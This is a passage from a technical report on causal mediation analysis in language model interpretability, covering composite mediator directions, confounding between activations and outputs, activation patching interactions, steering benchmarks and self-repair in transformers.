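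With Σ set to the identity, w no longer cancels correlated noise, so it may be a poor measure of the concept when a few directions vary much more than the rest. The joint effect doesn't change because it doesn't involve Σ. A common mistake would be to set Σ to the identity but keep the regression's covariance vector s in place of b. Since s = Σb, this gives the pattern in which activations vary with the outcome, which can point in a very different direction from the slope b.

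### When prompts are few

The effect that MaxIE finds in pure noise can be large when prompts are few. Suppose that neither path exists, that half the prompts contain the concept and that Y has a standard deviation of 2 logits at a given A. In the estimation set, the largest indirect effect will then be about 2p/√(n(n − p)) logits for n prompts and p coordinates:

| Prompts | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
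|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With 5,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, pure noise produces a composite with an apparent effect of almost 4 logits. The composite's effect on new prompts would be about zero. The table assumes independent prompts. Prompts that share templates or landmarks are not independent, so real analyses need more prompts than the table lists. Computing b from gradients removes most of the noise in b but leaves the noise in d.

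The test based on cos φ accounts for this noise. At the 5% level, it can detect values of |cos φ| down to about 0.07 for a width of 768 (the smallest GPT-2 model) and 0.03 for a width of 4,096, regardless of the number of prompts. These thresholds hold only for the angle computed with Σ. If the identity replaces Σ, chance can produce larger cosines because the noise in a points mostly along high-variance directions.

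When coordinates outnumber prompts, the threshold depends on the number of prompts, not the width, and is about 0.09 with 500 prompts. In Zihuai He's simulations of this case, with 200 mediators and a fairly strong signal on both paths, the test detected mediation in 13% of datasets with 40 observations and 53% of those with 140. A researcher with few prompts would do better to estimate b from gradients, and either replace Σ with the identity matrix or estimate it with a heavy penalty.

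### Which path existing methods use

Researchers have many other ways to find directions in a model. In the linear model, most of them correspond to one of the vectors above:

| Method | Direction it finds | Path used |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | a | Concept to activations |
| Concept probe | roughly d | Concept to activations |
| Outcome probe | b, sometimes mixed with d | Activations to outcome |
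| Average gradient | b | Activations to outcome |
| Concept activation vectors | roughly d, then scored with b | First path to choose, second to score |
| Distributed alignment search | trained on patching results | Both |
| MaxIE | d/\|d\| + b/\|b\| | Both |

The first two rows differ only in how they treat Σ. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* that linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, gives the difference in means if one assumes equal variance in all directions and no correlations.

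Hedström and colleagues use an outcome probe, a linear probe trained to predict the model's error (1 minus the probability of the correct answer) from its activations. If the predicted error w·x is above a threshold, they add the smallest vector that brings it down to the threshold. This vector is a multiple of w, so they use a reading direction as a writing direction, and the true error may not fall as predicted. They guard against this by testing candidate thresholds on separate data. If no threshold improves accuracy by more than a statistical margin, they don't steer. With ten thresholds and 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 6 percentage points by their formula.

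When an outcome probe is trained without the exposure and the concept also affects Y through routes around x, the probe can use x to guess whether the concept is present. Its weights are then b plus a multiple of d. They lie in the same plane as MaxIE's composite, but the mixture depends on the size of the direct effect and isn't chosen to balance the two paths.

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, combine the paths in sequence. A classifier first learns to separate examples of a concept from other inputs. Its weight vector is the concept's direction, and the method then checks how often the output would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. In the linear model, this check gives the sign of d·b, which can differ from the sign of the joint effect a·b. In the two-coordinate example, d = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0), so d·b is zero and the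 method would find no influence, although half the concept's effect passes through x. Using the difference in means as the direction would give a·b and avoid the problem.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search comes closest to optimising a direction for its indirect effect. It starts from a hypothesis about which intermediate variables the model computes, and looks for the part of the activation vector that holds one of them. To find it, the method learns a rotation of the activation space by gradient descent (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023). For each pair of prompts, it rotates both activation vectors, copies a few of the rotated coordinates from one run into the other, rotates back and completes the forward pass. Training adjusts the rotation so that the output matches what the hypothesis predicts.

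*MIB* gives an arithmetic example with two prompts, "17+25=" and "30+47=". The hypothesised variable is the carried 1, which is present in the first sum but not in the second. If the method has found the right coordinates, copying their values from the second run into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. Copying the entire second sum would fail this test because it would change the answer to 77.

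Under the linear model, training a single direction v only to increase the change in the logit difference would produce a/|a| + b/|b|, which is MaxIE's composite with Σ replaced by the identity. In practice, training rewards the predicted answer, and pairs like the arithmetic one also penalise directions that carry other information. MaxIE cannot do this with a single exposure. However, the method requires a detailed hypothesis and many suitable pairs. Mueller and colleagues add that the trained direction can overfit like any other fitted model. The original version also needs a separate search for the number of coordinates to copy, which *Interpretability at Scale* replaces with a mask learned during training.

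### How the directions compare

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many of these methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The methods in the first three rows below learned each concept from 144 texts, half of which expressed it. Wu and colleagues took existing sparse autoencoders and used a separate language model to write the steering prompts. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines another language model's ratings of how well the steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads. These are the averages over the four layers:

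| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Concept probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. The distinction between reading and writing directions predicts this gap, because adding *a* changes the activations as the concept does and adding *d* generally doesn't. But the small training sets may also have hurt the probes, so the comparison doesn't establish that this distinction explains the gap.

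The two autoencoder rows support the same distinction. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, or features, from unlabelled activations. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly reduced steering.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to measure a concept and to steer the model. The vector's dot product with the activations measures the concept and determines how much of the vector to add. Training improves the model's prediction of texts that express the concept. ReFT-r1's steering score, the highest of any direction-based method in the benchmark, suggests that using both paths helps. But ReFT-r1 optimises the effect of actual interventions on text, whereas MaxIE would optimise a regression coefficient, so the result is only indirect support for composite mediators.

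Jørgensen and Hansen later argued that *AxBench* had underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better. The comparison favours the autoencoders, because the researchers chose concepts that had a good feature, while *AxBench* fixed the concepts first. Surprisingly, removing a filter that selected features by their effect on the output made little difference. Unlike in *AxBench*, the features that detect a concept well also seem able to produce it.

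*MIB* compares directions by patching instead of steering. It found that distributed alignment search did best and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. The only team that tried to locate concepts improved substantially on existing methods with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. This suggests that a linear composite may miss part of what a model represents, though one entry is weak evidence.

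Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, selects attention heads by their indirect effect on the answer and adds their average outputs to the residual stream. Another, task vectors, replaces the residual vector with one from a prompt that contains worked examples. Both gave highly variable results, even though the researchers searched over every layer and, for function vectors, also over the number of heads and the steering strength.

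The third method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of late and early layers. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, left Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B unchanged, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rely on assumptions about transformers that hold only in some models. Selecting components by their indirect effect, as in the function vector method, did not make steering reliable, so a composite mediator would also need testing in each new model.

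## Where the no-confounding assumption fails

A regression of the output on activations recovers the slope vector b only if nothing else affects both the activations and the output, but in a language model something nearly always does. We can divide each prompt into the concept A and its remaining content C, such as the wording and subject. A and C together determine every activation and every logit, so any confounding must start with one of them.

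As in the drug example, randomising the exposure prevents confounding of its effects on the mediators and the outcome, but the mediators' effects on the outcome can still be confounded. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling indirect effects through multiple mediators*, make the same point about studies with several mediators.

### From the concept to the activations and the output

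A researcher who writes the prompts can get the benefit of randomisation by pairing every surrounding text C with both values of the concept A, which makes A independent of C. The differences in average activations and average output between the two values of A are then unbiased estimates of the shift vector a and the total effect, respectively.

Prompts collected from natural text don't have this property, because concepts occur together. Suppose French words appear in 50% of passages about Paris landmarks and 10% of passages about Roman ones, and that French words raise the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" by 2 regardless of the landmark. The French words then add 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 logits to the apparent total effect of the landmark, and 0.4 times their own vector to the estimate of a.

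The remedy is to compare passages with French words only to each other, and passages without them only to each other. This requires the researcher to have thought of French words as a possible confounder and to have passages of all four kinds. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that vary between the texts in a pair. If some kinds of text are missing because sentiment and topic always change together, though, the method recovers a mixture of the two, and more pairs of the same sort won't separate them.

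Editing prompts by hand avoids the problem of concepts that occur together, but there are many ways to switch a concept on, and they may have different effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an intervention ill-defined, because "the effect of the concept" doesn't specify what the edited prompt should be. It lists three remedies from the causal inference literature: specify the edit more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across different edits, or establish when an average over edits is meaningful. It also compares the effect of an edit with the effect of harmless changes in wording. In the landmark example, a researcher could replace the Colosseum with the Trevi Fountain, which is also in Rome. If that changes the logit difference almost as much as replacing it with the Louvre does, most of the measured effect doesn't come from the change of city.

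### From the activations to the output

Careful prompts do not protect the link from x to Y. Let z stand for the vectors at all the other token positions at the chosen layer. In the linear model,

z = gA + v

Y = b·x + k·z

where g is the concept's shift in z, v is the variation in z that comes from C, and k is the effect of each coordinate of z on the output. Putting the first equation into the second gives the outcome equation used so far, with direct effect c = k·g and remainder e = k·v. The remainder therefore consists of what C does to the output by way of other positions. The same C also produces u, the variation in x.

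To find what the regression estimates, fix A. The covariance of x with Y is then Σb + Γk, where Γ is the matrix of residual covariances between the coordinates of x and those of z. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the fitted slope vector:

b + Σ⁻¹Γk

The bias, Σ⁻¹Γk, is zero only if x is uncorrelated with z's contribution to the output, k·z, among prompts with the same A. There is little reason to expect this, since attention copies the same content to many positions. If a text is about art history, for instance, the vectors at most of its later tokens probably reflect that.

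Suppose there is one coordinate at each place, with b = 0, so that later layers don't use x, and k = 1, Σ = 1, Γ = 0.6 and a = 1. The fitted slope is 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the apparent indirect effect is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, although overwriting x would change nothing. If the concept also shifts z by 1, the total effect is 1 and all of it goes through z, but the regression attributes 60% of it to x. If the concept doesn't shift z, the total effect is zero, but the regression gives an indirect effect of 0.6 and a direct effect of −0.6, which looks like two opposed mechanisms. More prompts would reduce the sampling error in these estimates but not the bias.

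With many coordinates, the bias in the joint indirect effect is a·Σ⁻¹Γk, or d·Γk. This is the covariance, at a given A, between the composite that best separates prompts by concept and the other positions' contribution to the output. Suppose the concept moves this composite by six standard deviations, as in the earlier example of an accurate probe. If the other positions' contribution has a standard deviation of 2 logits and a correlation of 0.1 with the composite, the bias is 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2 logits. The estimate is more vulnerable when the concept is easy to read from the activations, because the large shift multiplies any error in the slope.

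The bias also affects MaxIE, because MaxIE solves for b from the covariance of x with the output. Its significance test is biased too, and can reject the hypothesis of no mediation even when every entry of b is zero, if Γk is nonzero.

Joshi and colleagues give a version of the same argument for refusal. A layer's activations may predict whether a model will refuse a request because they cause the refusal, or because an earlier layer represents some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Observation can't distinguish between these explanations.

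Unlike an epidemiologist, a researcher with access to the model can estimate the bias. They can compute k from the average gradient of Y at the other positions, and Γ and Σ from the recorded activations. Comparing Σ⁻¹Γk with the gap between the regression slope and the average gradient at x shows how much of that gap comes from confounding.

### Confounders that the concept changes

An activation can confound the link from x to Y and also respond to the concept, as insomnia does in the drug example. Such confounders are common throughout a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual connection around each layer carries earlier activations both into a component and past it to later layers. Causal theorists call a variable on both routes a recanting witness.

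For an example, let z now be a coordinate from an earlier layer that feeds both x and the output. Switching the concept on raises z by 1. Suppose that

x = z + r and Y = x + z

where r is unrelated variation in x, and z (at a given A) and r each have a variance of 1. The concept raises the output by 2, of which 1 goes through x and 1 goes around it. Three plausible analyses give three answers:

| Analysis | Shift in x | Slope on x | Indirect effect |
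|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore z | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adjust both regressions for z | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjust only the regression for Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring z attributes part of z's effect to x. Adjusting both regressions for z removes the concept's whole effect on x, because that effect passes through z. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same problem in medical research, where treating such a variable as an ordinary confounder is no safer than leaving it out.

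Loh and colleagues recommend the analysis in the last row, which gives the right answer, for linear models without interactions. They treat z as one more mediator. The regression for Y includes every mediator, but the regression for each mediator includes only the exposure and background variables, so the shift covers the exposure's effect on that mediator by every route. The analyst doesn't need to know which mediators influence which. In one of their simulations, four mediators shared a hidden cause. Wrongly modeling a chain from one mediator to another gave an estimated effect of 0.14 along a path whose true effect was zero, whether there were 50, 200 or 1,000 observations. The recommended method estimated the effects through individual mediators without bias.

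An unmeasured variable z biases the result if it affects both a mediator and the output, and its effect on the output runs other than through x. Hidden causes shared only by the mediators do not bias the result, so the coordinates of x can be correlated to any degree.

Outside linear models, a confounder z that the exposure changes creates a deeper problem. Pearl's indirect effect combines the x that a prompt would have with the concept and the bypass activations it would have without the concept. Since z affects both, the indirect effect depends on how z with the concept relates to z without it in the same unit. In a study of people, researchers can observe only one of these two values of z for each person. Miles (2022) adds, in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule out such confounders.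 Researchers usually get around the missing information by assuming that certain outcomes under exposure are independent of mediator values without exposure, an assumption that no experiment can prove false.

Interventional effects are defined by giving each unit a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution among exposed units with the same background variables, rather than the value that unit would have had under the exposure. The interventional indirect effect is the average change in the outcome when the draws come from the exposed distribution instead of the unexposed one. This definition doesn't pair one unit's two possible values, so a study can estimate the effect even if the exposure changes some confounders, provided it has measured them.

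When there are several mediators, Loh and colleagues draw each one's value separately. The total effect is then the sum of the direct effect, the separate indirect effects, and a term for the mediators' dependence on one another. In their linear model, that term is zero unless the mediators interact and the exposure changes their covariance.

A measure of mediation should be zero when the exposure affects no individual through the mediator, but Miles points out that interventional effects can be nonzero in this case. Suppose that in half the prompts, the concept raises x from 0 to 1 but later layers don't use x. In the other half, x stays at 0 with or without the concept, but later layers would add its value to the output. The concept doesn't act through x in any prompt. But if x is drawn at random from its values in prompts with the concept, half the draws are 1, and x affects the output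 in half the prompts, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

The same error occurs when a composite mediator analysis multiplies the average shift by the average gradient. Both averages are 0.5 in this example, so their product is 0.25. With a language model, one can avoid the error by multiplying the shift by the gradient for each pair of prompts and then averaging the products.

### Conditioning on the mediators themselves

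The usual conditions for a causal interpretation involve adjusting for background variables that precede the exposure. In the paper that introduces MaxIE, Zihuai He instead adjusts for the candidate mediators, which changes what the conditions mean.

One of the assumptions requires that, given the exposure and all the candidate mediators, the composite carries no further information about what the outcome would be at any given value of the composite. But the composite is w·x, so it is constant once the mediators x are given. The condition therefore holds for any data, however badly confounded.

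Another condition requires that, given x, the exposure carries no information about the value the composite would take with the concept present. Suppose two prompts have identical activations x, but only one contains the concept. The composite is w·x in both. For the prompt that contains the concept, this is already the value with the concept present. For the other prompt, adding the concept would change the composite to w·x + w·a. The condition requires these two values to be equal, so w·a must be zero and the concept can't affect the composite. The only exception is when the activations always determine whether the concept is present, because then no such pair of prompts exists and the condition holds trivially.

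Only the linearity assumption is left to exclude confounding. It states that the regression errors are independent of both the exposure and the candidate mediators. For the outcome regression, this excludes the bias Σ⁻¹Γk but, as shown earlier, also forces w to be a multiple of b. For the regression of the composite on the exposure, the assumption can't hold in any useful case. The error there is w·u, which is a function of A and x. Such a function is independent of A and x only if it is constant, and then the composite has no variation left to estimate a slope from.

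These are probably slips in stating standard conditions. They don't affect the algebra, so MaxIE still finds the weights with the largest h(w). But because of the slips, the paper gives no usable account of when h(w) is a causal effect. Its discussion of limitations doesn't mention confounding.

To fix this, one would condition on background variables and require only that the error in the composite be independent of the exposure. In a language model, the background variable is C.

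### A deterministic network has no spare variation

Conditioning on all of C is impossible in practice, and it would also leave no variation in x from which to estimate b. A language model computes the same x every time it runs on the same prompt, so fixing A and C also fixes x.

If some patients take aspirin because they happen to have it in the house, and this has nothing to do with the outcome under study, the variation works like a small experiment. Nothing comparable happens in an ordinary forward pass, because all the variation in x at a given A comes from C, which can also affect the output by other routes. Adjusting for more of C removes confounding, but it also removes the variation that the regression needs. This is why closely matched prompts are good for estimating a but poor for estimating b.

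The random perturbations described in the previous section supply the missing accidental variation. The researcher draws them without regard to the prompt, so they are unrelated to C and their covariance with z at the same layer is zero.

Prompts with and without the concept can also overlap too little. The mediation formula at the start of this report uses the outcomes of *unexposed* units at mediator values typical of *exposed* ones. If the two groups' average scores along d are six standard deviations apart and the scores are normally distributed, only about one in a billion prompts without the concept reaches the average score of prompts with it. The regression gets around this by fitting a line within each group, where most scores lie within two standard deviations of the average, and extending it across the gap, where there is too little data to confirm that the line continues.

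### Measuring everything that could carry the effect

Including z among the mediators also removes the confounding. The vectors at all token positions after a given layer form a complete cut, because later layers compute the output only from these vectors. With the whole cut as the mediator, no other activation can affect Y independently of it, so the bias Σ⁻¹Γk and the direct effect both disappear.

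The composite mediator must include every token position, even those before the landmark, unless the opening words are the same in every prompt. The vectors at those earlier positions vary with C and affect the output, so leaving them out brings the confounding back. It doesn't open a route around the cut for the concept, because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the landmark can't affect the positions before it.

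A complete cut also lets us check the fitted model. If the output is a linear function of the activations in the cut, the fitted direct effect should be zero up to sampling error. If it clearly differs from zero, the output isn't linear in those activations, or a penalty has shrunk the slopes too far.

The check can detect curvature but can't rule it out. Let x = A + u, where A is 1 for the half of the prompts that contain the concept and 0 for the rest, and u is standard normal. If Y = x³, the concept raises the average output by 4, but the regression gives an indirect effect of 4.5 and a direct effect of −0.5, even though the whole effect goes through x. If Y = x², the total effect and the fitted indirect effect are both 1, so the direct effect is zero and the check passes, even though this function is also curved.

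The main drawback is size, since a prompt of 30 tokens in a model of width 4,096 gives 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 coordinates. An unpenalised regression needs more prompts than coordinates, and Σ has about 15 billion entries, which take up about 60 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The prompts also need to be aligned so that each coordinate has the same role in every prompt.

The joint indirect effect through a complete cut equals the total effect at every layer, so measuring it also does little by itself to show where the concept acts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, sees no reason to expect a bottleneck like this among more interpretable units, such as neurons, attention heads and learned features.

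Mueller illustrates why bottlenecks matter with a hiker who ducks under a rolling boulder and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. The boulder has a second route to the outcome, since it can hit the hiker. Likewise, if x is only part of the residual stream, showing that a concept changes x and that x changes the output doesn't show that the concept changes the output.

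An ordinary transformer has one small complete cut, the vector at the final position after the last attention step. Information no longer moves between positions after that step, so this vector alone determines the next-token logits. But only the last MLP and the unembedding remain, and most of the computation that an interpretability researcher cares about has already happened.

One can also build a small cut into a network. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attach a new output stage to a trained network without changing its weights. An encoder turns the trained network's last hidden layer into one short vector per named concept, and a single attention layer computes the output from these vectors alone. For an aircraft controller, the cut has four concepts (such as "climb" and "dive") with 16 numbers each, so 64 numbers replace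 the hidden layer. They prove that nothing confounds the link from the concept vectors to the output. Once the vectors are fixed, the output can depend only on random noise in the final stage, which is independent of everything before it.

The lack of spare variation still matters. To ask what would happen if a concept were present in an input that lacks it, Rountree and colleagues train a separate model to generate plausible concept vectors. For evaluation, they instead use vectors from similar inputs, or from the nearest input if none is similar enough. Their results also describe the new output stage, which imitates the old one but may not use the same mechanism. Adding a bottleneck changes the model, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how an existing language model works.

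### What direct intervention leaves open

Overwriting x cuts its link to C, so Γ no longer matters and a complete cut is no longer necessary.

Activation patching also avoids the problem of confounders that the concept changes. It does so by producing the combination of x and bypass activations that no study of people can observe, although the researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed.

Patching x into a run without the concept and removing it from a run with the concept give different results whenever x interacts with the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much the rest of the network can matter when GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name. Replacing the activations of all the attention heads outside a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's activations had already been replaced.

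The researcher also has to decide whether to let later activations respond to the new x. Normally they do, and the experiment measures everything that follows from the change. Freezing some of them at their old values leaves out any effect that passes through them. For a single direction, the researcher must also choose which vector to add, since many vectors change the composite by the same amount.

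The result also holds only for the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a change to the activations that makes a model refuse more often on a test set. Finding such a change doesn't identify *the* mechanism of refusal, and the change may not increase refusals on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards).

The right value at which to hold everything else depends on the purpose. Holding it at its value without the concept tests whether adding the concept at x would change an otherwise ordinary output. Holding it at its value with the concept tests whether removing the concept from x would prevent an effect that already occurs.

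## Where linearity fails

Direct intervention removes confounding, but it doesn't make a network linear. A single composite can describe a concept's effect only if the output changes in proportion to x, the concept moves x along one line, and the slopes are the same in every prompt. Language models violate all three conditions to some extent.

### A gate and a rescaling

Suppose the output is the product of two coordinates, Y = x₁x₂, so that neither has any effect without the other. The concept moves the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 1. How much of that effect passes through x₁ depends on the method:

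| Method | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one coordinate into the run without the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one coordinate from the run with the concept | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift times gradient, without the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift times gradient, with the concept | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift times average gradient along the line | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Regression across prompts | ½ | ½ | 1 |

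The last row assumes that half the prompts contain the concept and that the two coordinates otherwise vary independently. The regression then gives a joint indirect effect of 1, equal to the total effect, and a direct effect of zero. These figures do not show the gate, although no intervention on a single coordinate has an effect of one half.

MaxIE would return the composite (1, 1), and patching along that direction changes the output by 1, whichever run the researcher starts from. But the effect isn't proportional to the size of the shift. The first half of the shift raises the output by ¼, and the second half raises it by ¾.

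Normalisation, which every current transformer uses, is a second source of curvature. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for a common version, RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Dividing by the vector's length is enough to show the problem. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the output be the second coordinate after the division, 4/5 = 0.80. Adding 3 to the first coordinate gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2, so the output falls by almost a third, to 0.55, even though the readout ignores the first coordinate. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.29 instead of the actual 0.25.

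With thousands of coordinates, the effect is usually much smaller. If we add a vector at right angles to x that is a tenth as long as x, and the readout ignores it, the logit difference shrinks by 0.5%. If the added vector is as long as x, the logit difference shrinks by 29%. Normalisation is therefore a minor problem for the natural shift of most concepts, but it becomes serious under strong steering. McGrath and colleagues avoid it in part of their analysis by keeping the divisor at its value from the original run, which makes the last step linear but leaves out a real effect of the change.

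### Interaction effects in activation patching

The gap between 0 and 1 for x₁ is the interaction between a mediator and the routes around it. For any component M of a transformer, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it, in the notation used here, as

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

The total effect is the sum of the effect of changing M alone, the effect of changing the bypass alone, and this interaction. Noising counts the interaction as part of M's effect, but denoising does not. For the gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so it accounts for the entire effect.

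They also prove that the interaction equals δ·Hε, where δ is the change in M's output, ε is the change in the bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the region between the four runs. Its size is at most |δ| times |ε| times the largest curvature in that region. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers are affine (linear apart from a constant) between the runs, however far apart the activations are, and small if the two prompts barely differ.

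The experiments fit the formula. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's activation gradually from one value to the other, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 by each version of patching and compared the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. It was 0.603 for gender bias and 0.509 for name completion with unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for name completion was only 0.15.

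This is another reason to use closely matched prompts, but a small interaction between near-identical prompts doesn't mean that the model is linear over larger changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so a method can pass a benchmark built on such models and still fail on a trained one.

Their most detailed study uses 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentions a name twice and the model has to complete it with the other name, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the apple. The second prompt has the same template but unrelated names, none of them repeated. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this task to 26 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 model and worked out what each group of heads does. These are the effects of five of them on the logit difference:

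| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup for the copying heads | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Turns attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes the correct name down | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

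Noising is the more common method, but it ranks backup heads too low. Four heads that behave much like the main copying heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Even the most important copying head drops from 1st to 12th. Denoising, however, misses most of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, because it patches them into a prompt with no repeated name. Their ranks run from 2nd to 26th by noising and from 19th to 139th by denoising.

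A composite mediator has only one slope, so it can't represent an interaction. The regression averages the slopes from prompts with and without the concept, which is why it gave ½ for the gate. A simple check is to fit the outcome regression separately to each group of prompts. If the slope vectors differ by more than sampling error, the indirect effect has two different values, and a single number can't describe both.

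Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching several components at once is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For 26 heads, that makes about 67 million interaction terms, and they can be large. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75.

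Components in different layers can interact without any curvature. If one head passes a signal to a second, and the output equals the second head's signal, then removing either head lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The interaction is 1 − 2 = −1, although everything is linear. The coordinates of a single activation vector can't feed into one another, so an interaction between two of them does mean that the output is curved.

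### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred token fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's own contribution to that logit. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lost the input they normally get from that layer.

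A later attention layer made up part of the difference by contributing more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally suppress the preferred token, made up the rest by suppressing it less. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, and others call it self-repair. The model had been trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so it had not learned the behaviour as a response to missing parts.

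Self-repair does not always violate linearity. Suppose a coordinate directly raises the output by 5, and a later MLP layer reads the same coordinate and lowers the output by 2. Removing the coordinate lowers the output by 3 rather than 5, so the MLP layer appears to compensate for the loss, although its response to the coordinate has not changed. The slope vector b contains the net effect of 3, so the linear model handles this case without correction.

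Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in those neurons in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions at each step.

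For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed reliably in proportion to the signal; 52 opposed the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three settings predicted two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The opposing directions already opposed the core neurons in the unmodified model, so removing the signal only reduced this opposition. Normalisation, which earlier work had identified as a cause of part of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the response.

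This supports linear methods within limits. The proportionality no longer held once the signal went past its value on the opposite statement. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task, and selected directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood.

Other recent results are harder to describe with a linear model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method therefore removes the main components first, then looks for others whose removal now matters more. It found backups in eight models besides GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copying weakened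 until they had almost no effect. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups must respond to more than the loss of that input.

A backup that stays inactive until something else fails contributes nothing to the gradient in the intact model. If a concept has such a backup, a·b can correctly describe small changes but overstate the effect of removing the concept from x entirely.

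### Concepts on a circle

The outcome can be perfectly linear in x and a composite still fail, if the concept has more than two values and these don't lie on a line. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A composite that points from the centre towards Monday has these values:

| Day | Composite |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
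| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

The composite separates Monday from the other days but doesn't separate Tuesday from Sunday. Rotating it slightly gives each of the seven days a different value, but no direction puts the days in calendar order.

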